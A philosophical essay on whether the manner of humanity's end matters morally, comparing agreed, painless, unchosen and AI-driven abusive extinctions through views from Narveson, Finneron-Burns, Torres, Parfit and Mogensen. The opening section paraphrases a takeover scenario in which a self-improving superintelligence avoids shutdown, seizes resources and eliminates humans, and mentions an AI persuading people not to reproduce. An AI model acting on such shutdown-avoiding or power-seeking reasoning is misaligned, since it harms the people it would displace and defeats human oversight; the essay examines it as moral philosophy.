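# Does it matter morally how humanity ends? Peaceful and abusive transitions to advanced AI

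## How humanity might end and what there is to judge

Existential ethics is the part of moral philosophy concerned with whether human extinction would be good or bad, and whether causing it would be right or wrong. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns writes in *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what that word means, that philosophers largely neglected the subject until recently. She is unsure whether this is because most people find the answer obvious or because they seldom think about it.

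Work on artificial intelligence has made the end of humanity a less remote subject. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) describe the usual worry, in which someone builds an AI system about as capable as a human. The system repeatedly improves its own design until it becomes a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Whatever its goals are, more resources would help it achieve them and being shut down would not, so it has reason to gather resources and remove threats. It then takes over the world and eliminates humans or permanently suppresses them. AI might also end humanity without violence, for example if a very persuasive system talked people out of having children.

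Humanity could end by agreement or through abuse. In the agreed end, everyone freely chooses to have no children, and humanity dies out in comfort over a century or so. In the abusive end, an AI system, or the people who control one, enslaves or abuses people for years before humanity ends. Neither leaves any humans, but many people feel that the two are very different because the abusive end has victims. We can say who suffered, how, and what lives they would otherwise have led. None of this depends on extinction, since slavery would be just as cruel if humanity carried on for another million years. In the agreed end, it is hard to find anyone with a complaint.

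However, this pair of cases is a crude test of what matters, because the two ends differ in pain, early death, freedom and whether anybody agreed. A person who recoils from the abusive end could be reacting to any of these. The reaction also leaves open whether the agreed end is a loss too, though a gentler one.

### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile P. Torres distinguishes two meanings of "extinction". Going extinct is the process or event by which humanity ends, including any suffering, death or coercion involved. Being extinct is the state afterwards, in which there are no humans. Torres compares this with the difference between dying and being dead. Someone may fear the pain of dying without dreading the thought of no longer existing, while someone else would dread no longer existing even if dying were painless. Similarly, two people who both call human extinction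 terrible may mean different things.

Nearly everyone accepts what Torres calls the consensus view, that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it causes suffering or involuntary early death. People disagree about whether it would also be bad for other reasons.

- On an equivalence view, extinction is bad or wrong only to the extent that going extinct is.
- On a further-loss view, being extinct is a source of badness in addition to any harm done in going extinct.
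- According to pro-extinctionism, being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most who hold this reject violent means.

If the death toll in a catastrophe climbed towards 100%, people in all three camps, apart from a fringe, would say that each death made things worse. They disagree about what happens after the last death. An equivalence theorist thinks the badness levels off, a further-loss theorist thinks it rises sharply, and a pro-extinctionist thinks that matters begin to improve.

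Horror and extinction can also occur separately. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom considers a Nazi-style Reich that takes in the whole world and lasts for a decade. He calls such an event extremely horrible but classes it as an "endurable" risk because humanity could eventually recover. Humanity survives the vast abuse in his example, while the agreed end is an extinction that involves no abuse. The abusive end involves both, so anyone who judges it has to ask how much of its badness comes from the abuse and how much from the extinction.

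### Four cases

The agreed end is both peaceful and consensual, so the two properties are easy to confuse. An end is peaceful if it comes without violence or suffering. It is consensual if the people concerned agreed to it, though what would make such an agreement valid is a separate and hard question. Each of the next two cases has one property without the other.

| Case | What happens | Suffering | Lives cut short | Who agreed |
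| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agreed end | Everyone freely chooses to have no children, and humanity dies out in comfort | None | None | Everyone |
| The painless killing | Something kills everyone at once, without warning or pain | None | All | Nobody |
| The unchosen decline | Humanity loses control and dwindles without violence, though nobody decided that it should | Little or none | Few or none | Nobody |
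| The abusive end | An AI system or its controllers enslave or abuse people for years before humanity ends | Years of it | Probably many | Nobody |

The consensus view gives no reason to call the agreed end bad. It does give a reason to call the painless killing bad, because people die early, unless one thinks, as Epicurus did, that death cannot harm the person who dies. The unchosen decline is harder to judge. If nobody suffers or dies early, the consensus view gives no reason to object to it, yet it seems odd to judge it the same as the agreed end when people had lost the power to decide otherwise. The consensus view counts the pain and deaths in the abusive end as bad, but whether slavery is bad beyond the suffering it causes is a separate question.

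Any of the four cases could leave behind a world with nothing of value in it, or one full of AI successors whose lives matter. In the takeover scenario that Greaves and MacAskill describe, the superintelligence goes on to settle other star systems with a large workforce that might consist almost entirely of AIs, and they think it plausible that these AIs would count morally.

Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, surveys views on what it would take for an AI to have moral status. Roughly, something has moral status if it or its interests matter morally in their own right. Many philosophers tie this to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Some think that consciousness is enough without such feelings, and others think that preferences might be enough without consciousness. An AI system could meet one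 of these criteria but not another.

Successors' lives could also matter morally and still go badly. Mogensen notes that digital minds might make the future extremely good or extremely bad. The machines that inherit the planet could be miserable after a gentle end or happy after an abusive one. Anyone who prefers the agreed end to the abusive one therefore has to say whether they would still prefer it if the successors were the same in both cases, and whether a large enough difference in how well the successors live would change their mind.

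### What counts as the end of humanity

On the simplest definition, humanity has gone extinct if humans once existed and no longer do. Nearly all the difficulty is in defining "humans". In the biological sense, humans are members of the species *Homo sapiens*, so humanity goes extinct when the last member dies.

Torres (Salon, 2023) distinguishes three outcomes. Terminal extinction happens when our species dies out forever. Final extinction happens when our species dies out and leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens when there are successors but they lack some attribute that matters. The agreed end of humanity is a terminal extinction whatever follows it, but a final extinction only if no AI successors carry on.

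Some of the most influential writers use "humanity" in a way that ignores terminal extinction. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, and Finneron-Burns reports that in later work he defines humanity itself as Earth-originating intelligent life. A superintelligence that killed everyone would be intelligent and would come from Earth, so if it also counts as a form of life, humanity would have survived by this definition. Bostrom can still call the event an existential catastrophe if the superintelligence devotes the world to some pointless goal, because that would curtail the potential of intelligent life. But his objection would then be to what the successor does with the future.

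Greaves and MacAskill set a stricter condition. They use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. By this definition, humanity would be extinct if an AI without moral status killed everyone, but might not be if the AI were conscious. This is why they discuss AI takeover as a "non-extinction" state, although they also say that the system would have an incentive to eliminate human beings. In that passage, they want to compare the value of different long-lasting futures that all contain a great many beings.

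Finneron-Burns thinks that these definitions leave people out. She tests definitions against imagined cases. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In a third, which she calls Hell on Earth, every human lives a wretched life, for instance under a totalitarian world government. She argues that the species survives in all three cases but humanity does not, so humanity must be more than the species. It must also be more than reason, culture and flourishing, because machines could have those, and humanity would then continue with no people in it. She concludes that humanity is human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and that replacement by AI would end it even if the machines could do everything we can.

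Her reason for insisting on bodies draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who distinguished between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. From the cosmic point of view, it may make no difference which species does science and writes music, but it matters to us that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind. This explains why people would mind being replaced, but it doesn't show that a universe of flourishing machines would be worse from a neutral standpoint.

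Her definition also has a strange consequence for the abusive end. If wretchedness is enough to end humanity, then humanity ends once enslavement has made everyone's life wretched, even though billions of people are still alive. The years of abuse after that point would count as part of being extinct rather than going extinct, so a judgment about how humanity ended would leave them out. The biological sense avoids this problem because it places all of the abuse before the end.

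Mogensen doubts that there is one right definition. He imagines a future with no human organisms but with billions of emulated minds, computer copies that descend from scans of human brains and have a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. Many people would value that outcome very differently from ordinary extinction. He thinks that whether it counts as survival depends on why one cares about survival. A person who wants to conserve an existing valuable thing will ask how closely the successors resemble us in mind and body. Someone who cares instead about the values that govern the future may not mind if those values become alien, as long as they change for the right reasons. That person might define successors as human if they arise through changes, above all changes in values, that could be ratified. Mogensen offers this definition as an option without adopting it.

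The table applies the five definitions to three ways in which AI could take humanity's place.

| What "humanity" means | AI without moral status kills everyone | Conscious AI kills everyone | Everyone freely gives way to conscious AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Homo sapiens* | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
| Earth-originating intelligent life | Survives, if the AI counts as life | Survives | Survives |
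| *Homo sapiens* and descendants of comparable moral status | Extinct | Survives, if the AI is a descendant of that kind | Survives, on the same condition |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
| Whoever follows us by changes that could be ratified | Extinct | Extinct | May survive |

Under the definition in the last row, whether humanity has ended depends partly on whether the successors killed people or people made way for them. Under the other four definitions, the manner of the transition doesn't affect whether humanity has ended, so if it matters, it must matter in some other way.

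None of these definitions changes what happens to the people alive at the time. Eight billion people would still die, whether or not their killer counts as one of our descendants. An equivalence theorist therefore doesn't need to choose between the definitions, but a further-loss theorist does, because what we lose by being extinct depends on who is left.

### Bad outcomes and wrong acts

Finneron-Burns says in passing that most people may think extinction obviously "bad (or wrong, depending on its cause)". The cause matters because "wrong" applies to acts, while "bad" applies to outcomes. If an asteroid killed everyone, that would be very bad, but nobody would have done anything wrong. If a government killed everyone, that would also be wrong.

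An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, while deontic claims are about what people ought to do. Mogensen discusses only axiology. He assumes that the goodness of outcomes matters to some extent for what we ought to do, and leaves open whether other things matter too. Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. They defend it first as an axiological claim, then use a further argument to reach the deontic version.

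Some positions that look contradictory are coherent once the two kinds of claim are separated. One can think the agreed end would be a terrible loss and still hold that nobody acted wrongly, because nobody has a duty to have children. One can also think that a world of happy machines would be better than ours, but that it would be wrong to kill eight billion people to get it. Most pro-extinctionists combine their claims in this second way. They would welcome an empty world but think it would be wrong to kill everyone to bring it about. Consequentialists have less room for such combinations because they judge acts only by their outcomes.

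AI makes it harder to say who, if anyone, does wrong. An asteroid cannot do wrong, and it is unclear whether an AI system can. If it cannot, any wrong in a painless killing by machine lies with the people who built or released the system. If they could not have known better, the killing may be morally closer to an asteroid strike. In the unchosen decline, even the builders may have done little that stands out as wrong. Any wrongdoing there would have to lie in many small decisions to let machines handle a little more.

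## The view that only the manner of the end matters

Equivalence theorists start from the ordinary idea that harm always happens to someone. Pain, terror and early death during the transition happen to particular people. After the last person has died, nobody is left to be lonely or disappointed, or to miss having grandchildren. It seems to follow that human extinction is only as bad as what people go through on the way to it. There are two main arguments for this conclusion, one about what can make people better or worse off and one about what people could reasonably object to.

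### Nobody is worse off for never being born

A stock complaint against utilitarianism is that if we ought to produce as much happiness as possible, we ought to have as many children as possible, so long as they would be happy on balance. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, replied that utilitarians have no such duty. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every duty arises on somebody's account, so we must be able to say whose happiness is at stake.
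2. What matters is whether our act makes that person's happiness go up or down.
3. Having a happy child makes nobody's happiness go up, and not having one makes nobody's go down. (This leaves out the effects on parents and everyone else, which he treats separately.)
4. So we have no duty to have a child just because the child would be happy.

The same reasoning applies to all children as to one. At the end of the paper, he asks whether the existence of a human race as such has any moral point. He answers that, at least on utilitarian grounds, a universe with people in it would be morally no better than one without.

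Narveson defends step 3 by saying that nobody gains when a happy child arrives. The step sounds wrong at first because the child plainly adds some happiness to the world. If N people have an average happiness of 1 and the child's happiness is 2, the average rises from 1 to (N + 2)/(N + 1). To show that the average can rise without anyone gaining, Narveson imagines a king who tells the people of Fervia that their general happiness is about to increase greatly, because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon become part of the country. The average goes up, but the Fervians who heard him are no happier than before. The king used "Fervians" for one group when he made the promise and for a larger group when he claimed to have kept it. The child is happy, but it isn't happier than it was before birth, because it didn't exist then.

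One reply is that existence is an unusual kind of benefit. *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* (Da Silva, 2015) describes the philosopher Jeff McMahan's suggestion that creating someone gives them a "noncomparative" benefit, which is good for them without being better for them than some alternative. But McMahan also accepts that if we don't create the person, the loss is impersonal, because there is nobody for whose sake we could regret it. His real disagreement with Narveson is therefore about whether every moral reason has to be for someone's sake.

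Narveson draws an analogy with promises. We ought to keep our promises, but we don't have to make as many as possible so that we can keep them. In the same way, we have duties to people once they exist, but no duty to create people so that we can have duties to them. The analogy will only persuade someone who already agrees with him. On the total view, happiness is good in itself, and the reason to create happy people is that they will be happy, whether or not anybody has a duty to them.

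Decades later, Narveson summed up the paper as arguing that utilitarianism commits us to making people happy but not to making happy people. By then he was no longer a utilitarian, but his point doesn't depend on utilitarianism. As Owen Clifton notes, many philosophers still use the slogan against the utilitarian case for postponing extinction.

### What nobody could reasonably reject

Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion about extinction without relying on utilitarianism. She uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which is roughly the view that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. To test a principle, we compare individuals' objections to it with individuals' objections to the alternatives. Each objection has to be personal, so nobody can reject a principle just because it would make the universe worse. People also can't add their objections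 together, so many mild objections don't outweigh one grave one.

She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She thinks a contractualist can accept only the last two.

People who would never be born have no grounds to reject a principle that lets us have no children, because they never have lives for it to affect. The loss of civilization isn't a ground for rejection either, because it is impersonal. Somebody alive today might mind very much that science and music will stop, perhaps because it makes their own work seem futile, but that objection is about what happens to them, so it belongs with psychological trauma.

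Pain and early death are the clearest grounds for a personal objection. Anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allowed others to torment or kill them for the sake of a new order. Trauma counts for the same reason, since people who dread the end suffer even if no one physically harms them.

Finneron-Burns concludes that if extinction had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people alive at the time, nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it, so it would not be wrong. Only involuntary effects count because people who choose to be the last generation may be sad about it, but they have accepted the sadness.

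In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object to how Finneron-Burns treats possible people. She and Johann Frick, another philosopher who discounts the loss of future lives, both assume that nonexistence can't harm merely possible people, who therefore have no claim on us to create them. Beard and Kaczmarek think that neither of the two moral theories requires this assumption, and that possible people could have an "existential" claim. Finneron-Burns makes a similar objection to a different paper of theirs, about our obligations to the past. In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), she argues that their case against extinction depends on an unsupported assumption that existential benefits are real and important.

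Even if possible people have claims, those claims may not make the agreed end wrong. Most people think a couple may decide against having another child, so the couple's freedom must outweigh the claim of the child they could have had. Contractualists compare objections one at a time, so if freedom outweighs the claim for one couple, it seems to do so for every couple, even when all of them make the same choice. These claims would matter more if one person secretly sterilised everybody, because that person's freedom is a much weaker reason than a couple's.

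Scanlon's test is also for whether an act is wrong, not whether an outcome is bad, so someone could accept everything Finneron-Burns says about it and still regret the agreed end. Narveson rules out this position because he denies that the empty universe is morally worse.

### The agreed end and the abusive end

On either argument, the agreed end is not wrong, because the children people choose not to have are not victims. Torres accepts the same conclusion if a superintelligence persuades everyone to stop having children, as long as it uses genuinely good arguments and no coercion.

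Narveson allows one exception. If the existing population would suffer unless it grew, he thinks society could perhaps require people to have children and punish those who could but don't. He expects this to be very rare. But a population dying out might well be in this position, since its last members would grow old with nobody younger to produce food or nurse them. The agreed end avoids this exception only because people die out in comfort, so something, presumably machines, must be doing that work.

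The abusive end is bad for every person who suffers it. Enslaving eight billion people for ten years is monstrous, and killing them afterwards adds eight billion deaths. On this view, the fact that no humans remain does not make the outcome any worse. A thousand years of slavery under an AI system, with each generation born into misery, would be much worse, even though humanity would survive.

Contractualists can explain more easily than utilitarians why the slaves have a complaint. Narveson expects critics to say that his view lets us increase slave populations to benefit everyone else. He believes they are mistaken but says he has no space to explain why. A contractualist can answer that each slave could reasonably reject the arrangement, however much other people gained from it.

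Torres is an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications", and thinks that the suffering and death in a catastrophe that killed everyone would be reason enough to do a great deal to prevent it. We tend to underestimate how bad it would be because we respond weakly to large numbers. The difference between three and four deaths in a murder spree feels far greater than the difference between 1,984,723 and 1,984,724 deaths in a war, though both are one death. Torres suggests breaking the total into smaller numbers and reading them out one after another. The qualifications are that Torres has some sympathy for the idea that being extinct would involve further losses, and for some arguments that it would be an improvement.

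### When everyone dies without noticing

The painless killing divides equivalence theorists because its only harm is early death. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, apparently because we are not around to experience it. An equivalence theorist who agrees with him has to say that the painless killing is no worse than the agreed end, even though it kills eight billion people who wanted to live.

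Most people will find this very hard to believe. The standard reply to Epicurus, which Handfield gives in *A good exit*, is that death harms us when it deprives us of a sufficiently good future, whether or not we are there to experience the deprivation. A thirty-year-old who dies in her sleep loses perhaps fifty years that would have been good for her. On this account, the painless killing is a vast harm to some eight billion people, even though they never find out about it.

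The same account has an odd consequence if people are compensated for extinction. Da Silva imagines that people can have a short period of extreme wellbeing only by dying early, and that this period is worth more to each of them than all the years they would otherwise have had. No one alive would be worse off overall, so on a person-affecting view the extinction would not be bad. If somebody forced this exchange on people who would have preferred their ordinary lives, a contractualist could still object that nobody had asked them.

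The reply to Epicurus also means that equivalence theorists need a more careful argument. They began by saying that being extinct can't be bad because nobody is left to bear it. But nobody is left to bear their own death either, so if death can still be bad, the absence of a sufferer doesn't show that being extinct is harmless. They should say instead that a loss has to belong to someone. The thirty-year-old existed, and we can compare the life she had with the longer one she would have had, whereas a child who is never conceived has neither. This distinction is respectable but less obvious than the idea that there can be no harm where nobody is around to feel it.

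### Being the last

Even a gentle end may hurt the people who live through it. Going extinct might cause a kind of suffering that other catastrophes usually don't, an idea Torres calls the no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis. People in trouble often comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world. People who know that it is can't say this, and they may feel despair or panic on top of whatever else is happening to them. Mary Shelley wrote about this in the novel *The Last Man*, whose narrator outlives everyone else in a pandemic and is crushed by loneliness.

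The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how we would react if we learned that the Earth was going to be destroyed soon after our own deaths, or if everyone became infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. The infertility case is more telling because it cuts nobody's life short, yet he conjectures that many of the things we care about would still stop seeming worthwhile. By contrast, we already know that everyone now alive will die, and we mostly carry on regardless. In a passage quoted in *Death and the Afterlife*, Boston Review's review of his book, he concludes that in one specific sense our own survival matters less to us than the survival of the human race.

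This is a guess about how people would react, and it may be wrong. Trisel (2004), in *Human extinction and the value of our efforts*, thinks people greatly exaggerate when they say that life would be pointless without future generations. In his view, our efforts can be significant even if their effects don't last, as long as we judge them by reasonable standards. A doctor who relieves a patient's pain has done something worthwhile even if both of them are among the last people alive. It is harder to say this about someone who has spent thirty years on a cancer treatment that won't be ready in time.

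Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, agrees that people have good reason to want successors, but he thinks the reason is personal. As Handfield explains, Lenman compares the last generation to a couple who plan to have children and discover that they can't. The couple's disappointment is reasonable, and the last generation would feel something similar when it found that nobody would carry on its projects. But humanity can't last forever, so some generation must be the last. Lenman therefore thinks "from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no very obvious difference" when this happens. Trisel finds this argument convincing.

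Lenman's argument is a good one against delaying extinction merely to spare the last generation its disappointment, since delay would only pass the disappointment on to other people. It isn't much of an argument against delaying extinction for other reasons. If humanity lasts another ten thousand years, several hundred more generations will live without being the last, and someone who holds the total view will want to count their happiness. Lenman's conclusion follows only if we have already decided not to count that happiness.

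Handfield argues that whichever generation is about to be the last would be better off if another one followed it. The people in that next generation would then have the misfortune of being last, but they couldn't say that the delay made them worse off, because without it they would not have existed. So person-affecting reasons always favour going on a little longer, which is surprising because the view was supposed to be indifferent to whether humanity continues.

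It also matters whether people need humanity to have a future or only need to believe that it has one. If belief is enough, the victims of the painless killing lose nothing of this kind, since they die expecting the world to carry on. If they need an actual future, a composer killed this way loses her future audience as well as her remaining years. That loss would happen to a particular person, as equivalence theorists require, but because there are no people afterwards. A strict equivalence theorist, who counts only suffering and early death, would have to deny that it is a loss.

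### Whether there is anything to regret

Many people will feel that this view is badly wrong because it implies that the agreed end is no loss. An empty Earth, with nobody left to read the books in its libraries, seems sad even if the last people died contentedly. Derek Parfit expresses a similar thought when he claims that the death of the last 1% of humanity would matter far more than the deaths of the other 99%.

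Narveson doesn't deny that people feel this way. He discusses the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, who preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings, but said he would not know how to argue with someone who felt otherwise. Narveson replies that this is because there is no moral argument to make. In his view, how large a population one prefers is a matter of taste, and so is whether one wants there to be any people at all.

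This conclusion is hasty. In many moral arguments, one side eventually runs out of ways to persuade the other. I might not know how to argue with someone who saw nothing bad about torturing cats, but I would not conclude that we merely had different tastes.

Equivalence theorists are more convincing when they explain why the empty Earth makes us sad. One explanation is that we imagine a visitor who loves what we love and is sad to see the Earth empty, though there would be no such visitor. Another is that we imagine being the last people, whose loss Lenman can accept because it is like that of the couple who can't have children. These explanations may account for the feeling, but they don't prove that it is mistaken. Someone who has heard them can still consistently think the empty Earth is worse.

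### Happy lives and miserable lives

Another objection is that the view seems to treat happiness and misery differently. Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to knowingly have a child who will live in constant agony. Defenders of the view need to explain why the misery of possible people gives us a reason not to create them if their happiness gives us no reason to create them.

A strict person-affecting theorist can't explain why we have reason not to create a child who would live in agony. The alternative for that child was never to exist, and if existing can't make a happy child better off, it can't make this one worse off. Handfield says this makes person-affecting reasons notoriously insensitive to suffering in future generations. Da Silva considers a choice between extinction now and a million years of people living lives not worth living. He thinks it implausible to deny that, other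 things being equal, we should choose extinction, but the strict theorist would have to be indifferent between the two.

Narveson tries to justify different rules by looking at the logic of duties. Consider the duty to relieve suffering:

*For every person x, if x is suffering, we should relieve x's suffering.*

People who don't have a child can't break this rule toward that child, because the child doesn't exist. If they have a child with an incurable and painful disease, they break it, because they could have prevented that child's suffering. A duty to make everyone as happy as possible would work the same way. Nobody breaks it by having no children, though they might break it by having a child who is less happy than possible. He concludes that the direct effects on a child can give us a duty not to have it but never a duty to have it.

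The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on how he words the duties. If we had a duty to ensure there are happy people, a generation that chose to have no children would break it. He would reject this duty because it doesn't arise for any particular person's sake, which takes us back to the first step of his original argument.

Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, gives a more intuitive explanation. Creating a miserable person is wrong because an actual person will then be miserable, not because a merely possible person is under threat. When we decline to create a happy person, no actual person goes without anything. This explanation fits well with contractualism, since the miserable person will exist and can object. A critic will answer that if we create the happy person, an actual person will be happy, and will ask why that shouldn't count in favour of doing so. Bennett's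 explanation shows why someone has a complaint in only one of the two cases, but the critic doubts that complaints are all that matter.

The different rules also cause trouble when we apply them to the whole future. Any long human future will include some people whose lives are not worth living. If their misery counts against that future and everyone else's happiness counts for nothing, it would be better for humanity to stop having children now. The equivalence theorist, who wanted to be neutral about being extinct, would become a pro-extinctionist. The theorist could avoid this by saying that happy lives can make up for miserable ones even though they give us no reason to create anyone. But then happiness would count only when there is misery to offset, which is odd.

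Lenman thinks it is wrong to bring people into the world when we know that they will suffer badly, but that we may expose them to the ordinary risks of human life. Narveson also limits the duty not to have miserable children to cases in which parents can predict the misery. These limits make sense for a couple, who can reasonably hope that their child will be fine. But humanity as a whole can't reasonably hope that every child will be fine, because among billions of births some children are practically certain to have terrible lives.

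## The view that the lost future matters however humanity ends

A contractualist who lets one couple decide against having children seems bound to let every couple do the same. By contrast, the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick writes in *Methods of Ethics* (1907) that "a universal refusal to propagate the human species" would be, for a utilitarian, "the greatest of conceivable crimes". He thinks one person's celibacy does no harm, but that common sense allows it only because nobody fears that too many people will copy it.

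The agreed end is this same refusal, made by people who live in comfort. Even people who wouldn't call it a crime can share the thought behind Sidgwick's judgment, which is that an enormous amount of happiness would never exist. That would be a loss even if the last people died content.

Derek Parfit made the best-known case for this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill only 80 million more. Parfit nevertheless thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. The survivors of the first war could rebuild, and civilization, which is only a few thousand years old, might then last for a very long time. In 2013, Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead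 and Matthew Wage drew the longtermist conclusion that the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of future generations, which they considered far worse than the painful deaths of billions.

Both of Parfit's wars are violent, so a reader who finds the last step terrible could be reacting to the 80 million killings. The agreed end involves no killings, but if Parfit is right about what makes the last step so bad, the agreed end is nearly as bad.

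### Adding up the future

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total wellbeing, summed over the lifetimes of everyone who ever lives. As Mogensen points out, each extra good life adds the same amount to this total, however many people there already are. So if the future could contain a vast number of good lives, nearly all the loss in extinction comes from the people who would never be born.

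The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion people could yet be born if humanity lasts another ten million years, the population stays steady and each person lives 100 years. That makes 5 × 10¹⁶ life-years.

Suppose that in the abusive end someone enslaves eight billion people for ten years and then kills them, forty years before they would otherwise have died. Suppose also that a year of enslavement is as bad as losing ten good years. Enslavement is then as bad for each person as losing 100 good years, and early death adds another 40. For eight billion people, this comes to about 1.1 × 10¹² life-years.

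| | Harm to people alive | Lost future | Loss on the total view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agreed end | 0 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| The painless killing | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 5.00003 × 10¹⁶ |
| The abusive end | 1.1 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 5.0001 × 10¹⁶ |

An equivalence theorist counts only the column for harm to people alive, so how humanity ends accounts for the whole moral difference between the agreed end and the abusive one. On the total view, how humanity ends changes the loss by about one part in 45,000.

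This result hardly depends on how bad one thinks slavery is. For the abuse to matter as much as the lost future, each year of it would have to be as bad as losing about 625,000 good years. Longtermists often consider much larger futures than Sagan did. Nick Bostrom has estimated that the universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people, and the abuse is negligible compared with the loss of a future that large.

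The comparison depends heavily, though, on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. Sagan's figures imply about five billion people alive at any time, so 1.1 × 10¹² life-years is only about 220 years of human existence. With a 0.5% risk of extinction each year, humanity could expect to last about another 200 years, and the abuse would be slightly worse than the loss of the future.

Anyone who calculates the loss therefore has to say what would have happened otherwise. Mogensen compares this with Jeff McMahan's example of a young woman who absentmindedly steps in front of a bus and is killed. If we imagine the bus hitting her a little less hard, she dies of her injuries a few weeks later, and she seems to have lost very little in the accident. McMahan says we should imagine that there was no bus. Mogensen thinks we should treat extinction the same way and imagine its cause removed as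 completely as we can. That is reasonable, but it leaves all the other possible causes of extinction in place, so a species that narrowly avoided enslavement by machines may still not have ten million safe years ahead of it.

### If AI successors follow

So far we have assumed that nothing of value comes after us. Suppose instead that AI successors inherit the world and enjoy as much wellbeing as future humans would have. On the total view, the loss is then zero in the agreed end and 1.1 × 10¹² life-years in the abusive end, which is exactly what an equivalence theorist would say.

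A small difference in how well the successors do could end this agreement. If they did even 0.01% better after the abusive end than after the agreed one, they would gain 5 × 10¹² life-years, more than four times the loss from the abuse, and the total view would rank the abusive end higher. If the successors were miserable on balance, the view would rank both ends below an empty world.

The sum also depends on what sort of lives the successors have. The economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy of emulated human minds in which most of the work is done by "spurs", copies that exist for minutes or hours to do a single task. On the total view, enough spurs with slightly pleasant lives could make up for the loss of the whole human future. Mogensen notes that the same future may be a catastrophe under critical-level utilitarianism. On that theory, a life with wellbeing w adds w − c to the value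 of the world, where c is a fixed level that the theory's defenders usually set above zero. A life of twenty pleasant minutes would almost certainly have wellbeing below c, so every extra spur would make the world worse.

### Losses that don't depend on numbers

Many people think the agreed end would be a loss for reasons that don't depend on adding up lives. Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something is closely connected with wanting it to last. Much of what we value, such as singing, friendship and jokes, consists of human activity or depends on it, and will end when we do. He also thinks the value of humanity itself gives us reasons to keep the chain of generations going. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, stresses that Scheffler wants the chain to continue only in conditions where people can flourish.

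How humanity ends matters more to this argument than to the one that adds up the value of the lost future. Enslaved people have sung and made friends, but their owners could forbid them to gather or sell their children. An abusive end would therefore damage much of what we value years before it killed anyone. An agreed end would let people keep up their friendships and traditions until nearly the last, though shared activities such as choirs would eventually have too few people to continue.

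Another argument is that extinction would leave important business unfinished. Jonathan Bennett proposed this in 1978, in the same paper in which he denied that we have to create happy people. Bruce Tonn and Jonathan Knutzen have since taken up the argument. The business might be a complete scientific theory of the universe. It might also be world peace and universal prosperity, which the historian I. F. Clarke listed in 1971.

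How much the manner of the end matters on this view depends on which unfinished business we mean. AI successors could complete physics after any of the four ends, perhaps sooner than we would have, but they could not complete the project of human beings learning to live together justly. The abusive end would wreck that project before stopping it, while people in the agreed end would at least have about a century to finish what they could.

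Kaczmarek and Beard think we also owe something to the dead. In the passage Fanciullo quotes, they say that past people made grave sacrifices for future generations, and that these sacrifices will be worthwhile only if those generations exist and have lives worth living. If so, ending humanity could still be wrong even if everyone alive agreed to it, because the people who made the sacrifices have no say.

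Johann Frick (2017) believes that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, as a great painting or a wonder of nature may be. Anyone who appreciates such a thing will want it to survive. Mogensen thinks this explains why people want humanity to continue indefinitely without wanting as many people as possible to be alive at once. Frick also wants humanity to flourish and not merely to "grimly soldier on". Enslaving everyone would therefore fail to respond properly to humanity's value, as well as harm each person enslaved.

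If humanity has final value, it is also harder for successors to make up for its loss. G. A. Cohen, whose conservatism about value Frick shares, held that we should be biased towards keeping a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something better. A museum would not destroy a Vermeer to make room for a slightly better painting. Similarly, someone who values humanity for its own sake could regret its replacement by happier machines, even if the transition were peaceful.

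Frick hopes to combine this with the intuition that adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse. Mogensen uses an example about two people, whose wellbeing appears in the table, to show that the combination is unstable.

| | Afryea | Beom-seok |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World 1 | 5 | Never exists |
| World 2 | 6 | 1 |
| World 3 | 5 | 5 |

World 3 differs from World 1 only in having an extra happy person, so by Frick's intuition it is not better. But World 3 is better than World 2, because the same people exist in both, and in World 3 they are equally well off and have more wellbeing in total. So World 2 can't be better than World 1, since otherwise World 3 would be better than World 1 too. Yet the move from World 1 to World 2 seems to add one good thing, Afryea's gain, and one neutral thing, Beom-seok's life, so the neutral life must somehow cancel out the gain.

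Billions of happy future lives could swallow up the final value of humanity in the same way, and the agreed end would then be no worse than carrying on. Neutral lives can also swallow up bad things, so equivalence theorists can give happy lives no weight and still deny that a few miserable lives would make it better for humanity to stop.

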